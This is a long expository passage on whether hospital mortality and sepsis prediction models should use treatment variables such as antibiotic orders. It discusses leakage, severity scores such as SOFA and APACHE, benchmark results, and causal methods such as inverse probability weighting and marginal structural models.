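The billing study's weakest inference is that models with similar scores draw on the same information. The full-record model used data from 216,221 patients at two hospitals, and its developers tuned it to each hospital. The billing models covered 973 hospitals without this tuning. AUROCs from different patients are also not directly comparable, because patients are easier to rank in a group that mixes the very healthy with the very ill.

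It is also debatable whether 0.89 is close to 0.95. If there are no ties, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 misranks 11 of every 100 pairs of patients, and one with 0.95 misranks 5. If both models had been tested on the same patients, using the full record would have cut the billing model's ranking errors by more than half.

The billing models used age as well as doctors' actions, and age predicts death without any clinical judgement. The researchers report that demographic and admission details alone captured most of the signal in the full-record models, which leaves less for the first-day charges to explain.

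Blood results and doctors' orders both reflect the patient's illness, so each can predict death without the other. Even if a model based on blood results gave the same patients the same scores as a model based on orders, that would not show that it depended on doctors' decisions.

A better test is to give one model the test orders, another the measurements and a third both, all for the same patients. Researchers did this in July 2026 with 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.905 with test-ordering patterns, 0.932 with laboratory values and vital signs, and 0.934 with both. Two other types of model gave similar results.

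Test-ordering patterns predicted death well, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues would expect. But adding them to a model that already used the measured values improved prediction by only 0.002, while adding the measured values to a model that used the ordering patterns improved it by 0.029. The measurements already contained most of the information that the orders gave about the risk of death.

This result does not show how much performance a model loses when antibiotics are removed. The researchers removed antimicrobial flags only from their sepsis models. The AUROC of the measured-values model then fell from 0.923 to 0.915, so that model must have included the flags despite its name. Also, only about a fifth of the admissions included time in intensive care. ICU staff test everyone often, so the pattern of their orders may be a weaker sign of how worried they are.

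Another recent study examined sepsis in 65,241 ICU stays from the same database. The researchers expected to find that sepsis models mostly learn how intensively doctors are caring for a patient, and they registered four criteria for this before opening the data. The Boston data met none of them. Removing inputs that reflected intensity of care lowered the AUROC by only 0.003, from 0.901. But the drop was 0.076 in a separate database from 208 American hospitals, and the researchers suggest that the Boston result may be specific to academic hospitals with very ill patients.

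If a model performs only slightly worse when retrained without treatment variables, they can be left out with little loss. But the small drop does not prove that the original model ignored them, because when two inputs overlap a model may rely on either, and retraining lets it switch to the other. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn that a single test of this kind, called an ablation, cannot establish how much clinical judgement contributed to the predictions.

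### When nobody orders the test

A model can also go wrong because of what is missing from the record. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a 2023 study of sepsis in emergency departments, concerns test results that exist only if a clinician was already suspicious. In its training data, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A yes/no flag for whether anyone had ordered the test would have an AUROC of about 0.75 for sepsis, without any use of the result. (Some of that comes from the definition of sepsis, in which a raised lactate can count as a sign of organ failure.)

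When a test result is missing, developers have to fill in some value. The study quotes the developers of an earlier sepsis model (AUROC 0.93 to 0.97), who used −9,999 because it performed better than the alternatives. The 2023 researchers call this an impossibly reassuring lactate result. That may be a little unfair, since the number's effect depends on what the model learned from it, but most patients without a lactate test did not have sepsis, so a model would probably learn to associate a missing test with low risk.

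The researchers fear that a doctor and a model could then mislead each other, which they call an "awareness deadlock". It would develop in four steps:

1. A doctor does not suspect sepsis, and so does not order a lactate test.
2. The model treats the missing result as a sign of low risk.
3. The doctor sees the low estimate and feels reassured.
4. The test comes later than it would have without the model.

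The paper presents this as a theoretical risk, and its data do not show how often it happens. But it cites a review of 107 prediction models, none of which accounted for the information that the presence of a measurement can carry.

An antibiotic flag in a mortality model is "no" both for a patient whose doctor ruled out infection and for a patient with an infection that nobody has noticed. Their risks of death may be very different.

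To avoid the problem, the researchers built a sepsis model from what they call "bland" data, which a hospital has for nearly every patient on arrival. It used nine variables, including age, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. Its AUROC was 0.77 in the test set and ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 across four hospitals. They considered this middling and warned that such a model would either raise many false alarms or miss many cases. They thought its best use might be to suggest that a clinician order a lactate test.

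A second version added the patient's major long-term illnesses and three yes/no questions, and its AUROC was 0.83 in the test set. The questions were whether the patient had fatigue or confusion, whether the patient had a combination of local symptoms, such as chest pain, and general ones, such as fever, and whether anyone had documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived. The last question reintroduces clinical suspicion as a predictor, but the suspicion is an earlier clinician's and would be available for a patient whom the emergency doctors had not yet seen.

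These scores cannot show how much accuracy a mortality model would lose under the same restriction, because the outcome and the patients are different. The loss should be smaller in intensive care, where monitors continuously record every patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels.

### Is an antibiotic record a legitimate input?

Computer scientists have reached a similar position through their work on leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports from 17 research fields of errors that affected 329 papers and, in some cases, led to wildly overoptimistic conclusions. In the paper's test case, the prediction of civil wars, complex models had appeared to outperform decades-old statistical methods only because of leakage.

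The following year, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), a group of 19 researchers, turned such lessons into *REFORMS*, a checklist of 32 questions. Under one item, authors justify each input as legitimate for the task. According to the checklist's guidelines, an input that is a proxy for the outcome can cause leakage.

Kapoor and colleagues give two examples, both involving treatments. One published model used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure, although a new patient would not yet be taking them. The other, a sepsis model from Epic, used antibiotics as an input. They call this an error because doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after they diagnose sepsis. The model's measured performance therefore benefited from information that would not have been available in real use.

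In the blood-pressure example, using the drugs as predictors is close to circular, because they were prescribed in response to the diagnosis being predicted. Antibiotics in a mortality model don't have this problem. Death does not cause the prescription, and an order for meropenem placed on Monday afternoon is available to a model that makes its prediction on Tuesday morning. Standing in for severity is also not a sufficient reason to leave antibiotics out, since low blood pressure does the same and no one wants to remove it.

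The condition that an input must be legitimate *for the task* still applies here. If the task is to warn doctors about patients whose illness they have not recognised, those patients will usually have no antibiotic order, so a score that depends on such orders is little evidence of how well the model would find them. If the task is to estimate how many of tonight's patients will die, the objection mostly does not apply. The checklist calls for a justification and does not ban treatment variables, so it is compatible with leaving them out for the first task and including them for the second.

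Some inputs should not be used in any early prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone in 180,640 patients, with AUROCs of about 0.97. That is better than the full-record model in the billing comparison, but the most important codes included cardiac arrest and an encounter for palliative care. Of 92 studies that used the Boston data to predict outcomes within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes. Antibiotic orders are a less obvious problem, because checking their timestamps may reveal nothing wrong.

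### How much would have to go?

Yang and colleagues (September 2026) make the most careful recent version of the argument. They accept that a model may use an order that was visible at the prediction time, but they object to treating the resulting score as evidence that the model would work before clinicians had recognised the problem, when no such order exists.

A model is likely to pick up doctors' judgement if the data contain it. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error, whether a clue came from the patient's body or from the doctor's response. In some experiments, neural networks relied on simple clues and ignored complex ones that predicted better. A doctor's order is a simple clue that reflects a great deal of information, including bedside impressions that are never recorded in the chart.

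Deleting the orders would not remove all of this judgement, because suspicion also leads clinicians to take more measurements. If a worried nurse checks a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes instead of every four hours, the lowest recorded reading is likely to be lower, because there were more chances to catch a drop. A model that uses the lowest blood pressure of the day therefore partly reflects the nurse's concern, even if its developers have deleted every drug and test order.

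A strict version of the rule would also have to exclude that minimum, the lactate result and most other non-routine tests. Few developers would accept a mortality model without them. A narrower rule that removes prescriptions but keeps measurements is easier to follow, but it reduces the model's dependence on clinical judgement without eliminating it. Whether the reduction is worth the lost information depends on who will use the estimate and what they have already done for the patient.

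## The case for keeping treatment variables in

A model can use an association to predict deaths without anyone knowing what causes it. If patients who have received meropenem die more often than patients who have not, the model can use that difference whether the drug, the infection or something else is responsible. A dose already given is as much a fact about the patient as a white-cell count, so researchers who keep treatment variables see no reason to leave it out of a forecast.

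Those who favour keeping treatment variables also want the model to benefit from things clinicians notice but instruments don't record. In the invented group with incomplete charts, the antibiotic flag made the estimate worse for the 30 severely ill patients whom the doctors had missed. But across all 1,700 patients with unremarkable charts, it moved the estimate closer to the true risk for 1,250 and further away for 450. That trade-off would be acceptable for forecasting deaths across the whole unit, but not for finding the 30 missed patients.

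Treatment also changes the measurements. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, point out that blood pressure may rise after a patient receives a vasopressor, so a study that ignores the drug can misjudge how the illness is developing. Two patients may both have an acceptable mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg when one needs no help and the other is on a large dose of norepinephrine. A model that includes only the pressure can't distinguish them. Sedation can instead make a patient look sicker. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, an article on updating that score, lists sedation as a confounder of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness, because a sedated patient can score badly without any brain injury.

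The argument that a model needs treatment variables because treatment can mask severity is weaker for antibiotics. They usually take a day or more to work, and they do not hold a vital sign at a normal value while the illness continues. Their most direct effect on a measurement is to make a blood culture taken after the first dose more likely to be negative.

In *Evaluation of medication regimen complexity as a predictor for mortality*, Sikora, Devlin and colleagues (2023) make the more practical argument that a score built only from drug orders should have no missing values. Only 533 of their 991 ICU patients had all the measurements needed for a SOFA score.

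### Severity scores that count treatment

Intensive care doctors have used treatment to measure severity for half a century. The Therapeutic Intervention Scoring System, which David Cullen and colleagues published in 1974, measured severity by treatment alone. It listed 57 interventions, each worth one to four points, and staff added up the points for those the patient had received. The idea was that sicker patients get more treatment, whatever their diagnosis. Hospitals later used versions of the system mainly to measure nursing workload, which it reflects more directly.

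William Knaus and colleagues left treatment out of APACHE, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, in 1981 because they wanted to compare patients across hospitals. The amount of treatment a patient receives depends on the hospital's equipment, staff and habits as well as on the illness, so a score based on treatment would partly measure the hospital. APACHE II, the 1985 version, uses 12 physiological measurements, age and chronic illness.

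Treatment affects APACHE scores even though they use physiological measurements. The score takes the worst values from the first 24 hours, and good care in the first hour can prevent some of those values from occurring. APACHE IV, from 2006, also includes whether the patient is on a ventilator.

The SOFA score, introduced in 1996, combines physiological measurements with treatment data. It gives zero to four points for each of six organ systems and grades circulatory failure largely by vasopressor dose. In the original version, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg earned one point if the patient was not on a vasopressor. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, a norepinephrine infusion at any dose earned at least three.

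That scale suited the prescribing of the 1990s. *External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that doctors then preferred dopamine and used vasopressors more sparingly, whereas they now favour norepinephrine and start it earlier. As a result, only 0.9% of patients scored two points in pooled data from about a million admissions.

The 2025 revision of the SOFA score keeps vasopressor dose but changes how it is scored. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, used data on 3.3 million patients from 1,319 ICUs in nine countries. The revised score sums the doses of norepinephrine and epinephrine, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. A total of up to 0.2 scores two points, above 0.2 and up to 0.4 scores three, and anything higher scores four.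 A second type of vasopressor, or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, adds a point to a low or medium dose. Only infusions that last at least an hour count. With these changes, 8.9% of patients scored two points.

Other parts of the new score also count treatment. A patient who needs dialysis for kidney failure gets the maximum four points for the kidneys, and the top two grades for breathing usually require ventilatory support.

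Ranzani and colleagues also had to account for hospitals that lack these treatments and for patients whose doctors have decided against using them. If scored on drugs alone, a patient with dangerously low blood pressure and no access to norepinephrine would seem fairly well. In such cases, SOFA-2 scores the blood pressure itself, giving four points for a mean below 40 mmHg. Similarly, a patient who meets the criteria for dialysis gets four points whether or not they receive it.

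The revised score predicted death in the ICU only slightly better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.77. Ranzani and colleagues say they mainly wanted the points to describe organ failure better, and were not necessarily trying to improve prediction or compete with APACHE.

Neither version of SOFA gives points for antibiotics, and there is good reason to treat them differently from vasopressors. Doctors and nurses keep adjusting norepinephrine to reach a target blood pressure, so the dose reflects how much support the circulation needs. The dose of an antibiotic depends mostly on the drug, the site of infection, and the patient's weight and kidney function. SOFA is therefore a strong precedent for including organ support in a mortality model but a weak one for including an antibiotic flag.

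### A score for medication complexity

Sikora and colleagues tested whether the whole drug chart adds anything to the standard severity scores. They used the MRC-ICU, a medication regimen complexity score with 35 weighted items. Vancomycin counts for three points, while a norepinephrine infusion and topical chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, count for one each. These weights would be strange in a measure of severity but make more sense as a measure of how much attention a drug needs from a pharmacist. *The use of electronic health record embedded MRC-ICU as a metric* examines the score for that purpose.

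The patients were a random sample of adults who had spent at least a day in intensive care in the University of North Carolina health system. Adding the medication score to APACHE II and SOFA raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.76 to 0.81. The test set held only about 100 of the 521 patients with complete data, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

On its own, the medication score had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Each extra point was associated with 5% higher odds of death before adjustment for APACHE II and SOFA, but with 6% lower odds after adjustment (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.90 to 0.98).

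Sikora and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal level of medication for a given severity of illness, but there are more mundane explanations. Almost a third of the patients were in cardiac units, and patients recovering from planned heart surgery routinely receive many drugs and usually do well. SOFA already counts vasopressors, so once it is in the model, the remaining variation in the medication score may come largely from drugs that have little to do with how ill the patient is.

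In a follow-up, *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, Murray, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a larger set of models from the same 991 patients. They expected machine learning to use the medication score better than ordinary regression had. The largest models used 27 variables from admission and the first 24 hours, including the medication score, vasopressor use, ventilation, laboratory results and both severity scores.

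| Model | AUROC in the test set |
|---|---|
| APACHE II | 0.72 |
| SOFA | 0.81 |
| APACHE II, SOFA and medication score | 0.82–0.83 |
| Regression with all 27 variables | 0.86 |
| Three machine-learning models | 0.82–0.85 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and machine learning did no better than regression. The study can't show exactly how much the medication score contributed, because no model combined APACHE II and SOFA without the score. The combined model beat SOFA alone by only 0.01 or 0.02, and APACHE II may account for some of that. The medication score ranked 17th in importance in two of the machine-learning models, and it had no independent association with death in the regressions.

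The test set was also small. It held about 198 patients, and the reported sensitivities imply that 18 of them died.

Murray and colleagues then tested the models on 4,878 later patients from the same health system and 12,290 from Oregon Health and Science University. Performance fell in both groups. The regression with all 27 variables dropped from 0.86 to 0.55 in Oregon, which is close to useless. A random forest, one of the machine-learning models, held up best, at 0.78 in the later patients and 0.80 in Oregon, but its calibration was poor.

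The evidence doesn't show that the medication score caused this collapse. The regression fitted 27 variables, several with many categories, to a sample with about 79 deaths, so it probably captured a good deal of noise. The patients also differed. In the later North Carolina group, 95% were in medical ICUs and 20% died, compared with 41% and 10% in the original sample. To find out whether treatment variables made the models less reliable elsewhere, the researchers would have had to repeat the validation without them.

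Murray and colleagues warn that their methods suit prediction, not causal inference, so the medication score's importance in a model does not show whether drugs help or harm. Yet they also justify including medication data on the grounds that drugs affect patients' outcomes, and they speculate about a "just right" amount of medication. The case for keeping treatment variables does not depend on either idea, since including even an ineffective drug improved the forecast in the 2,000-patient example.

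### Adding treatment to sepsis models

*MIMIC-Sepsis* offers a more direct comparison because it reports results for the same models with and without treatment inputs. Huang, Yang and Rahmani built it from the Boston database as a benchmark, a shared dataset with fixed tasks for comparing models. It covers 35,239 ICU patients with sepsis, 14.5% of whom died in hospital.

Two of the four tasks are to predict death in hospital and length of stay from the first six hours of the sepsis record. In the other two, the model repeatedly uses the previous six hours to predict whether the patient will develop septic shock or need vasopressors within the next 24. The researchers tested a simple linear model and two neural networks designed for sequences, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) and a transformer. The table gives each AUROC first without treatment inputs, then with them.

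| Outcome | Linear | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.844 → 0.845 | 0.825 → 0.838 | 0.864 → 0.863 |
| Septic shock | 0.876 → 0.881 | 0.879 → 0.885 | 0.919 → 0.925 |
| Need for vasopressors | 0.823 → 0.924 | 0.779 → 0.911 | 0.810 → 0.927 |

Adding treatment inputs made almost no difference to mortality prediction. Only the LSTM improved noticeably, and it still performed worse than the transformer did without treatment data. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so even the LSTM's gain of 0.013 might not recur in a second training run. Results for length of stay were also mixed, with the transformer's average error rising slightly from 2.70 to 2.81 days.

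The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that treatment variables substantially improve performance, particularly for transformers. That is true only of the need for vasopressors, and even there the LSTM gained more than the transformer did. (The text puts the LSTM's gain at 0.112, but the figures in the tables differ by 0.132.)

The gain for vasopressors is not very surprising, since vasopressor dose is one of the inputs. A patient who is on norepinephrine now will probably need it in the next day, and the paper doesn't describe excluding such patients. Septic shock has a similar problem, because the benchmark defines it partly by two of the treatment inputs: a vasopressor requirement and at least two litres of fluid in the previous 12 hours.

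Huang, Yang and Rahmani think treatment added little to the mortality models because its effects may not have appeared within six hours. That may be right, but a treatment variable can help a model before the treatment has had any effect, because it shows that a doctor was worried. The short window may also matter because the data come in four-hour blocks, so six hours includes very little treatment history.

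The researchers added vasopressors, fluids, ventilation and antibiotics as a single group, so the results cannot show what antibiotics contributed to any of the models. They represented antibiotics by their timing and the number of different drugs. They also used antibiotic records to select patients, counting either an antibiotic or a positive culture as a sign of suspected infection, so those records are less useful for distinguishing between the patients in the study.

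Patients who received antibiotics died more often than those who did not, as did patients who received vasopressors. Huang, Yang and Rahmani attribute this to confounding by indication.

### Describing patients and estimating their prognosis

Treatment variables are least controversial when used to describe a group of patients. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*, compared sepsis patients from the Boston database with 492 from an unnamed hospital. All of them had received vasopressors or similar drugs on their first day. The median SOFA-2 score was 8 in Boston and 9 in the other hospital, and the median lactate was lower in the other hospital. But 36% of the other hospital's patients received dialysis or a similar treatment on the first day, compared with 7% in Boston, and 61% died within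 28 days, compared with 23%. The SOFA-2 and lactate figures alone would have made the two groups look much more alike than they were.

The same study provides good evidence for using treatment to estimate prognosis once treatment has begun. The main analysis covered 11,892 Boston patients who were still alive and in the ICU after 24 hours. The models predicted mortality from the end of that first day, using only treatments already given. Mortality rose with the highest vasopressor dose of the day, from 11.3% in the lowest of four dose bands to 47.4% in the highest.

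Huang, Pan and colleagues tested how much vasopressor data added to the SOFA-2 points for the other five organ systems, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.708. Adding the peak vasopressor dose raised it to 0.735. Adding five yes/no flags instead, one for each drug, raised it to 0.763. One possible reason that knowing which drugs a patient received was more useful than knowing the dose is that doctors usually add vasopressin when norepinephrine is not enough, so its use can mean that the first treatment was failing. Of the patients who died, 32% had received vasopressin, compared with 11% of survivors.

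A family asking on the second day whether a patient is likely to live would want an estimate that takes the patient's vasopressin into account. The doctor knows about the drug but may not know how much it should change the odds. The researchers evaluated the flags model only on Boston data, so it still needs testing elsewhere. Even their simpler formula, based on the SOFA-2 total alone, predicted only about half the deaths in the unnamed hospital. They also caution that the drug associations are not treatment effects.

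### Comparing hospitals

Hospitals are often compared by dividing the number of deaths in each by the number a model predicts for its patients. A ratio below 1 suggests better results than expected. This comparison is made long after the patients have left, so it does not matter whether doctors learned anything new from the treatment record. Leaving treatment out could also be unfair to a hospital that admits patients whose blood pressure is normal only because they are already on norepinephrine, since its patients would appear healthier than they were.

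The main objection is that heavier treatment can make a hospital's patients look sicker, which was the reason for basing APACHE on physiology. In the first version of the 2,000-patient example, where antibiotics had no effect, 24.7% of treated patients died. If a second hospital had 2,000 identical patients and the same 310 deaths, but gave everyone antibiotics, a model from the first hospital that used only the antibiotic flag would predict 494 deaths there. The second hospital's ratio of observed to predicted deaths would be 0.63, and it would wrongly appear to have prevented 184 deaths.

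Real models have other inputs, so the distortion would normally be smaller, but it can occur even with a well-designed score. If a patient's mean arterial pressure falls to 65 mmHg, one unit may start low-dose norepinephrine while another gives fluids and waits. On the original SOFA scale, the patient would get three points in the first unit and one in the second. SOFA-2 narrows the gap to one point.

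The association between a treatment and death can also differ between hospitals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival prediction for heart failure complicated by sepsis*, developed a model on data from many American hospitals and tested it on the Boston database. One of its ten inputs was phenylephrine, another vasopressor. In the development data, 11.6% of the patients who died had received it, compared with 3.5% of survivors. In Boston, the figures were 7.3% and 10.8%. Anyone who applied the first pattern to the Boston hospital would treat phenylephrine as a sign of danger, although it was more common among survivors there. The model's AUROC fell from 0.746 to 0.699 in Boston, but many other differences between the patients could have contributed.

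For these comparisons, treatment that began before the patient reached the unit is the safest kind to include, because the unit had no control over it. If the unit chose the treatment, the model needs something like SOFA-2's alternative rules, which give points for a measured need even when the patient does not receive the treatment. It is hard to see an equivalent for antibiotics, since no single measurement shows that a patient needs them.

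### Early warning and treatment decisions

The case for treatment variables is much weaker when the model is supposed to warn doctors. Zhang and colleagues hope their model will help clinicians identify high-risk patients promptly, but its two most important inputs after age were ventilation and norepinephrine. Clinicians already know that a patient receiving both is at high risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues raised this objection with their billing models, and it applies even though prediction needs only association.

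Using such a model to decide whether to treat is worse still, because the doctor would be mistaking an association for the effect of a drug. In the analysis by Sikora and colleagues, each point on the medication score was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.94 after adjustment. Vancomycin is worth three points, and 0.94 cubed is 0.83, so adding it to the model would lower a patient's predicted odds of death by 17%, whether or not the patient had an infection. Adding chlorhexidine would lower them by 6%, the same as adding norepinephrine.

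## The case for modelling treatment as a decision that can change

A predicted risk of death always assumes something about treatment. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of dying within 28 days will receive some treatment during those days, and different treatment might change the risk. Developers rarely state their assumption, and neither dropping antibiotics from the inputs nor adding an antibiotic flag specifies it. To model treatment explicitly, researchers would first name the decision the doctor faces and then estimate the patient's risk under each option. They call these estimates predictions under interventions.

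*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from heart disease. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, includes whether a person takes drugs for high blood pressure. For one woman who smokes and takes these drugs, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%, which falls to 8% when the drug input is changed to "no". This is probably because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the patients' risk. The lower figure therefore does not show that she would be safer without her tablets. A doctor who switched an antibiotic input from "yes" to "no" in a mortality model could likewise mistake a lower predicted risk for a benefit of withholding antibiotics.

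### Three different risks of death

Let X stand for what is known about a patient at the prediction time, and A for whether the patient receives antibiotics.

**P(death | X, A)** is the risk of death among patients with the same X who actually received antibiotics, or among those who did not, depending on A. A model with an antibiotic flag estimates this risk, which is relevant when a family asks how many patients like this one, treated the same way, died.

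**P(death | X)** is the risk among all patients with the same X, whatever their treatment. A model without the flag estimates this, but treatment has not gone away:

P(death | X) = P(death | X, treated) × P(treated | X) + P(death | X, untreated) × P(untreated | X)

P(treated | X) is the hospital's prescribing policy. In the version of the 2,000-patient example where antibiotics work, the severely ill have a 40% risk of death with the drug and 50% without it, and doctors treat 90% of them. Their average risk is therefore 41%. If doctors treated only half of them, it would be 45% for the same patients and the same drug. A manager can use this average to estimate how many of these patients will die if doctors keep prescribing as they have done.

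**P(death if treatment were set to a | X)** is the risk of death if every patient with the same X followed strategy a, such as "start antibiotics now". Some papers write it using do(A = a). A doctor can use it to estimate what would happen to a patient under each option.

For the whole group of 2,000, with no other inputs, the three quantities give five different figures.

| Patients | Risk of death |
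|---|---|
| Those who received antibiotics | 24.7% |
| Those who did not | 8.8% |
| Everyone, with prescribing as it was | 16.4% |
| Everyone, if all had received antibiotics | 15.5% |
| Everyone, if none had | 19.4% |

If X includes true severity, the first and third quantities are the same. For a severely ill patient, both are 40% with antibiotics and 50% without. An ordinary model can therefore answer the doctor's question, but only if its other inputs account for all the confounding and none of them is a consequence of the treatment. Developers usually choose inputs to maximise accuracy, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, and there is no reason to expect those inputs to meet both conditions.

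Antibiotic records can still be used as model inputs. A dose given before the prediction time belongs in the inputs, X, because no later decision can undo it. The decision still to be made, A, is whether to continue the antibiotics.

When treatment can start after the prediction time, "risk of death" can mean several things. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) give the example of a 50-year-old starting dialysis, who may later receive a kidney transplant. The ten-year risk of death is about 43% if transplants remain as available as they were, but 59–62% if nobody receives one. The chance of dying before a transplant is 34%. All of these are reasonable answers to "what is my risk?", and a patient would want to know which one the doctor was quoting. For five of 16 published models of death on dialysis, the researchers did not report how they had handled transplants.

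It would be more useful to compare starting antibiotics now with waiting up to three hours for test results, or stopping on day 7 with stopping on day 14, than to compare treatment with no treatment. Clinicians would seldom consider never giving antibiotics to a patient in septic shock.

### Patients whose risk is low because of their care

Confusing these risks can endanger patients. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a project that estimated the risk of death for people in hospital with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because they had often received effective intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that had kept their risk low.

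Training a model only on untreated patients, which developers sometimes do to avoid the problem, selects the same people as setting the flag to "no". In the 2,000-patient example, such a model would learn from a group with a death rate of 8.8%. That rate was low mostly because doctors had judged these patients well enough to go without antibiotics.

### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting corrects for differences between treated and untreated patients that existed before treatment. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition, because they stand in for similar patients who were treated differently.

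Researchers first estimate each patient's probability of receiving the treatment they actually received. In the example, this is 0.9 for a severely ill patient who received antibiotics and 0.1 for one who did not. Researchers then weight each patient by 1 divided by that probability, so each of the 60 severely ill patients who did not receive antibiotics counts as ten people.

| Group | Patients | Probability of the treatment received | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
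|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, treated | 540 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 600 | 240 |
| Less ill, treated | 420 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1,400 | 70 |
| Severely ill, untreated | 60 | 0.1 | 10 | 600 | 300 |
| Less ill, untreated | 980 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1,400 | 87.5 |

After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each represent all 2,000 patients, including the 600 who were severely ill. Mortality is 15.5% with treatment (310 of 2,000) and 19.4% without it (387.5 of 2,000). Mortality was 15.9 percentage points higher with antibiotics in the crude comparison, but weighting recovers the true benefit, a 3.9-point reduction in mortality.

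These are averages for the whole group. To predict one patient's risk of death, researchers fit a model for death to the weighted data, with patient characteristics and treatment as inputs. They then enter that patient's characteristics and set the treatment input to each option in turn.

### When treatment changes from day to day

Intensive care doctors repeatedly reconsider whether to continue antibiotics. If a patient's lactate is high on Tuesday, the doctor is more likely to continue treatment and the patient is more likely to die, so researchers should adjust for it. But Tuesday's lactate also depends on whether Monday's antibiotics worked. Adjusting for it in an ordinary regression hides part of the benefit of Monday's dose, while leaving it out confounds the estimated effect of Tuesday's treatment.

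Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time in adult ICUs. Sixteen reported odds or hazard ratios both before and after adjusting for this kind of feedback, and in three of those the estimated effect changed direction.

A marginal structural model deals with the problem by using the later measurements to calculate weights but leaving them out of the final model. "Structural" means that the model describes what would happen under a given treatment, and "marginal" that it averages over the later measurements. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, adapted the method for clinical prediction. Applied to antibiotics, their recipe would run as follows:

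1. Divide the time after the prediction into short periods, such as days, and note whether the patient received antibiotics in each.
2. For each day, use everything recorded so far to estimate the probability of the treatment the patient actually received.
3. Estimate the same probability again, using only earlier treatment and what was known at the prediction time.
4. Multiply the daily probabilities from the limited information together, do the same for those from the full record, and divide the first product by the second. The result is the patient's weight.
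5. Fit a weighted model for death, with what was known at the prediction time and each day's treatment as inputs.
6. For a new patient, enter a strategy, such as antibiotics for seven days and then none.

Suppose a patient received antibiotics on the first day but not the second. Lactate rose overnight, so most doctors would have continued. The probabilities of treating on the first day and not treating on the second were 0.9 and 0.2 given the full record, and 0.6 and 0.5 given only what was known at the prediction time. The patient's weight is (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2), or 1.67. This patient counts for more than one person because few patients with a rising lactate went without antibiotics.

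Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two time points. They calculated the share of patients who would be treated if doctors treated everyone with a predicted untreated risk above 40%. This was 29.2% with the marginal structural model, 15.1% with a model that used initial treatment as an ordinary input, and 2.9% with one that ignored treatment. So in this simulation both of the usual approaches would have left many high-risk people untreated. The marginal structural model had an advantage, though, because simulated treatment depended only on information that the researchers had recorded.

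They also used the primary care records of 2.97 million people in England to predict cardiovascular disease over ten years. Starting treatment at a 10% risk would have put 26.2% of people on statins under the marginal structural model, compared with 22.6% under a model that ignored later statin use. The marginal structural model was almost perfectly calibrated among people who never took a statin, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. The researchers explain that risk factors tend to develop more favourably in people who remain untreated. A model that was right about everyone's untreated risk should therefore, if anything, predict slightly too many events in this group.

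*Prediction Under Interventions* offers a better test, which reweights the people who followed a given strategy to represent everyone, then compares predictions with outcomes. The authors checked the test on simulated data against "perfect" validation sets in which everyone had followed the strategy. No such set exists for real patients, so using the test on real data relies on the same assumptions as the model.

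### Where antibiotics strain the assumptions

Weighting gives the right answer only if three assumptions hold. Statisticians call them exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

Exchangeability means that the researchers have recorded and adjusted for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For antibiotics this is doubtful, because doctors respond to signs that they don't record. In the version of the example with incomplete charts, the drug works, but only half of the severely ill patients have charts that show how ill they are. Weighting by charted severity then gives a risk of death of 21.9% if everyone receives antibiotics and 13.9% if nobody does. This removes about half of the crude difference, but the drug still appears to increase the risk of death, and the researchers could not detect the error from their data.

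Positivity means that some patients of every kind received each treatment. In septic shock, guidelines recommend immediate antibiotics, so there may be almost no untreated patients for comparison. If the doctors in the example had treated 594 of the 600 severely ill patients, each of the other six would have counted as 100 people. We would expect three of those six to die, and a fourth death would raise the estimated risk without antibiotics from 19.4% to 24.4%, a bigger change than the drug's entire effect. Capping extreme weights makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias.

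Many datasets have no untreated patients. The 104,248 adults studied by Pak and colleagues had all received intravenous antibiotics within 24 hours of arrival, so their records can inform decisions about when to treat but not whether to treat.

Repeated decisions make the shortage worse, because fewer patients follow any particular strategy from start to finish. Smit and colleagues cite a study that searched the records of 3,855 patients for the best sepsis treatment, but only a few dozen patients' worth of data supported the strategy it recommended. Yet 54 of the 79 studies in their review never mentioned positivity, and only seven mentioned all three assumptions.

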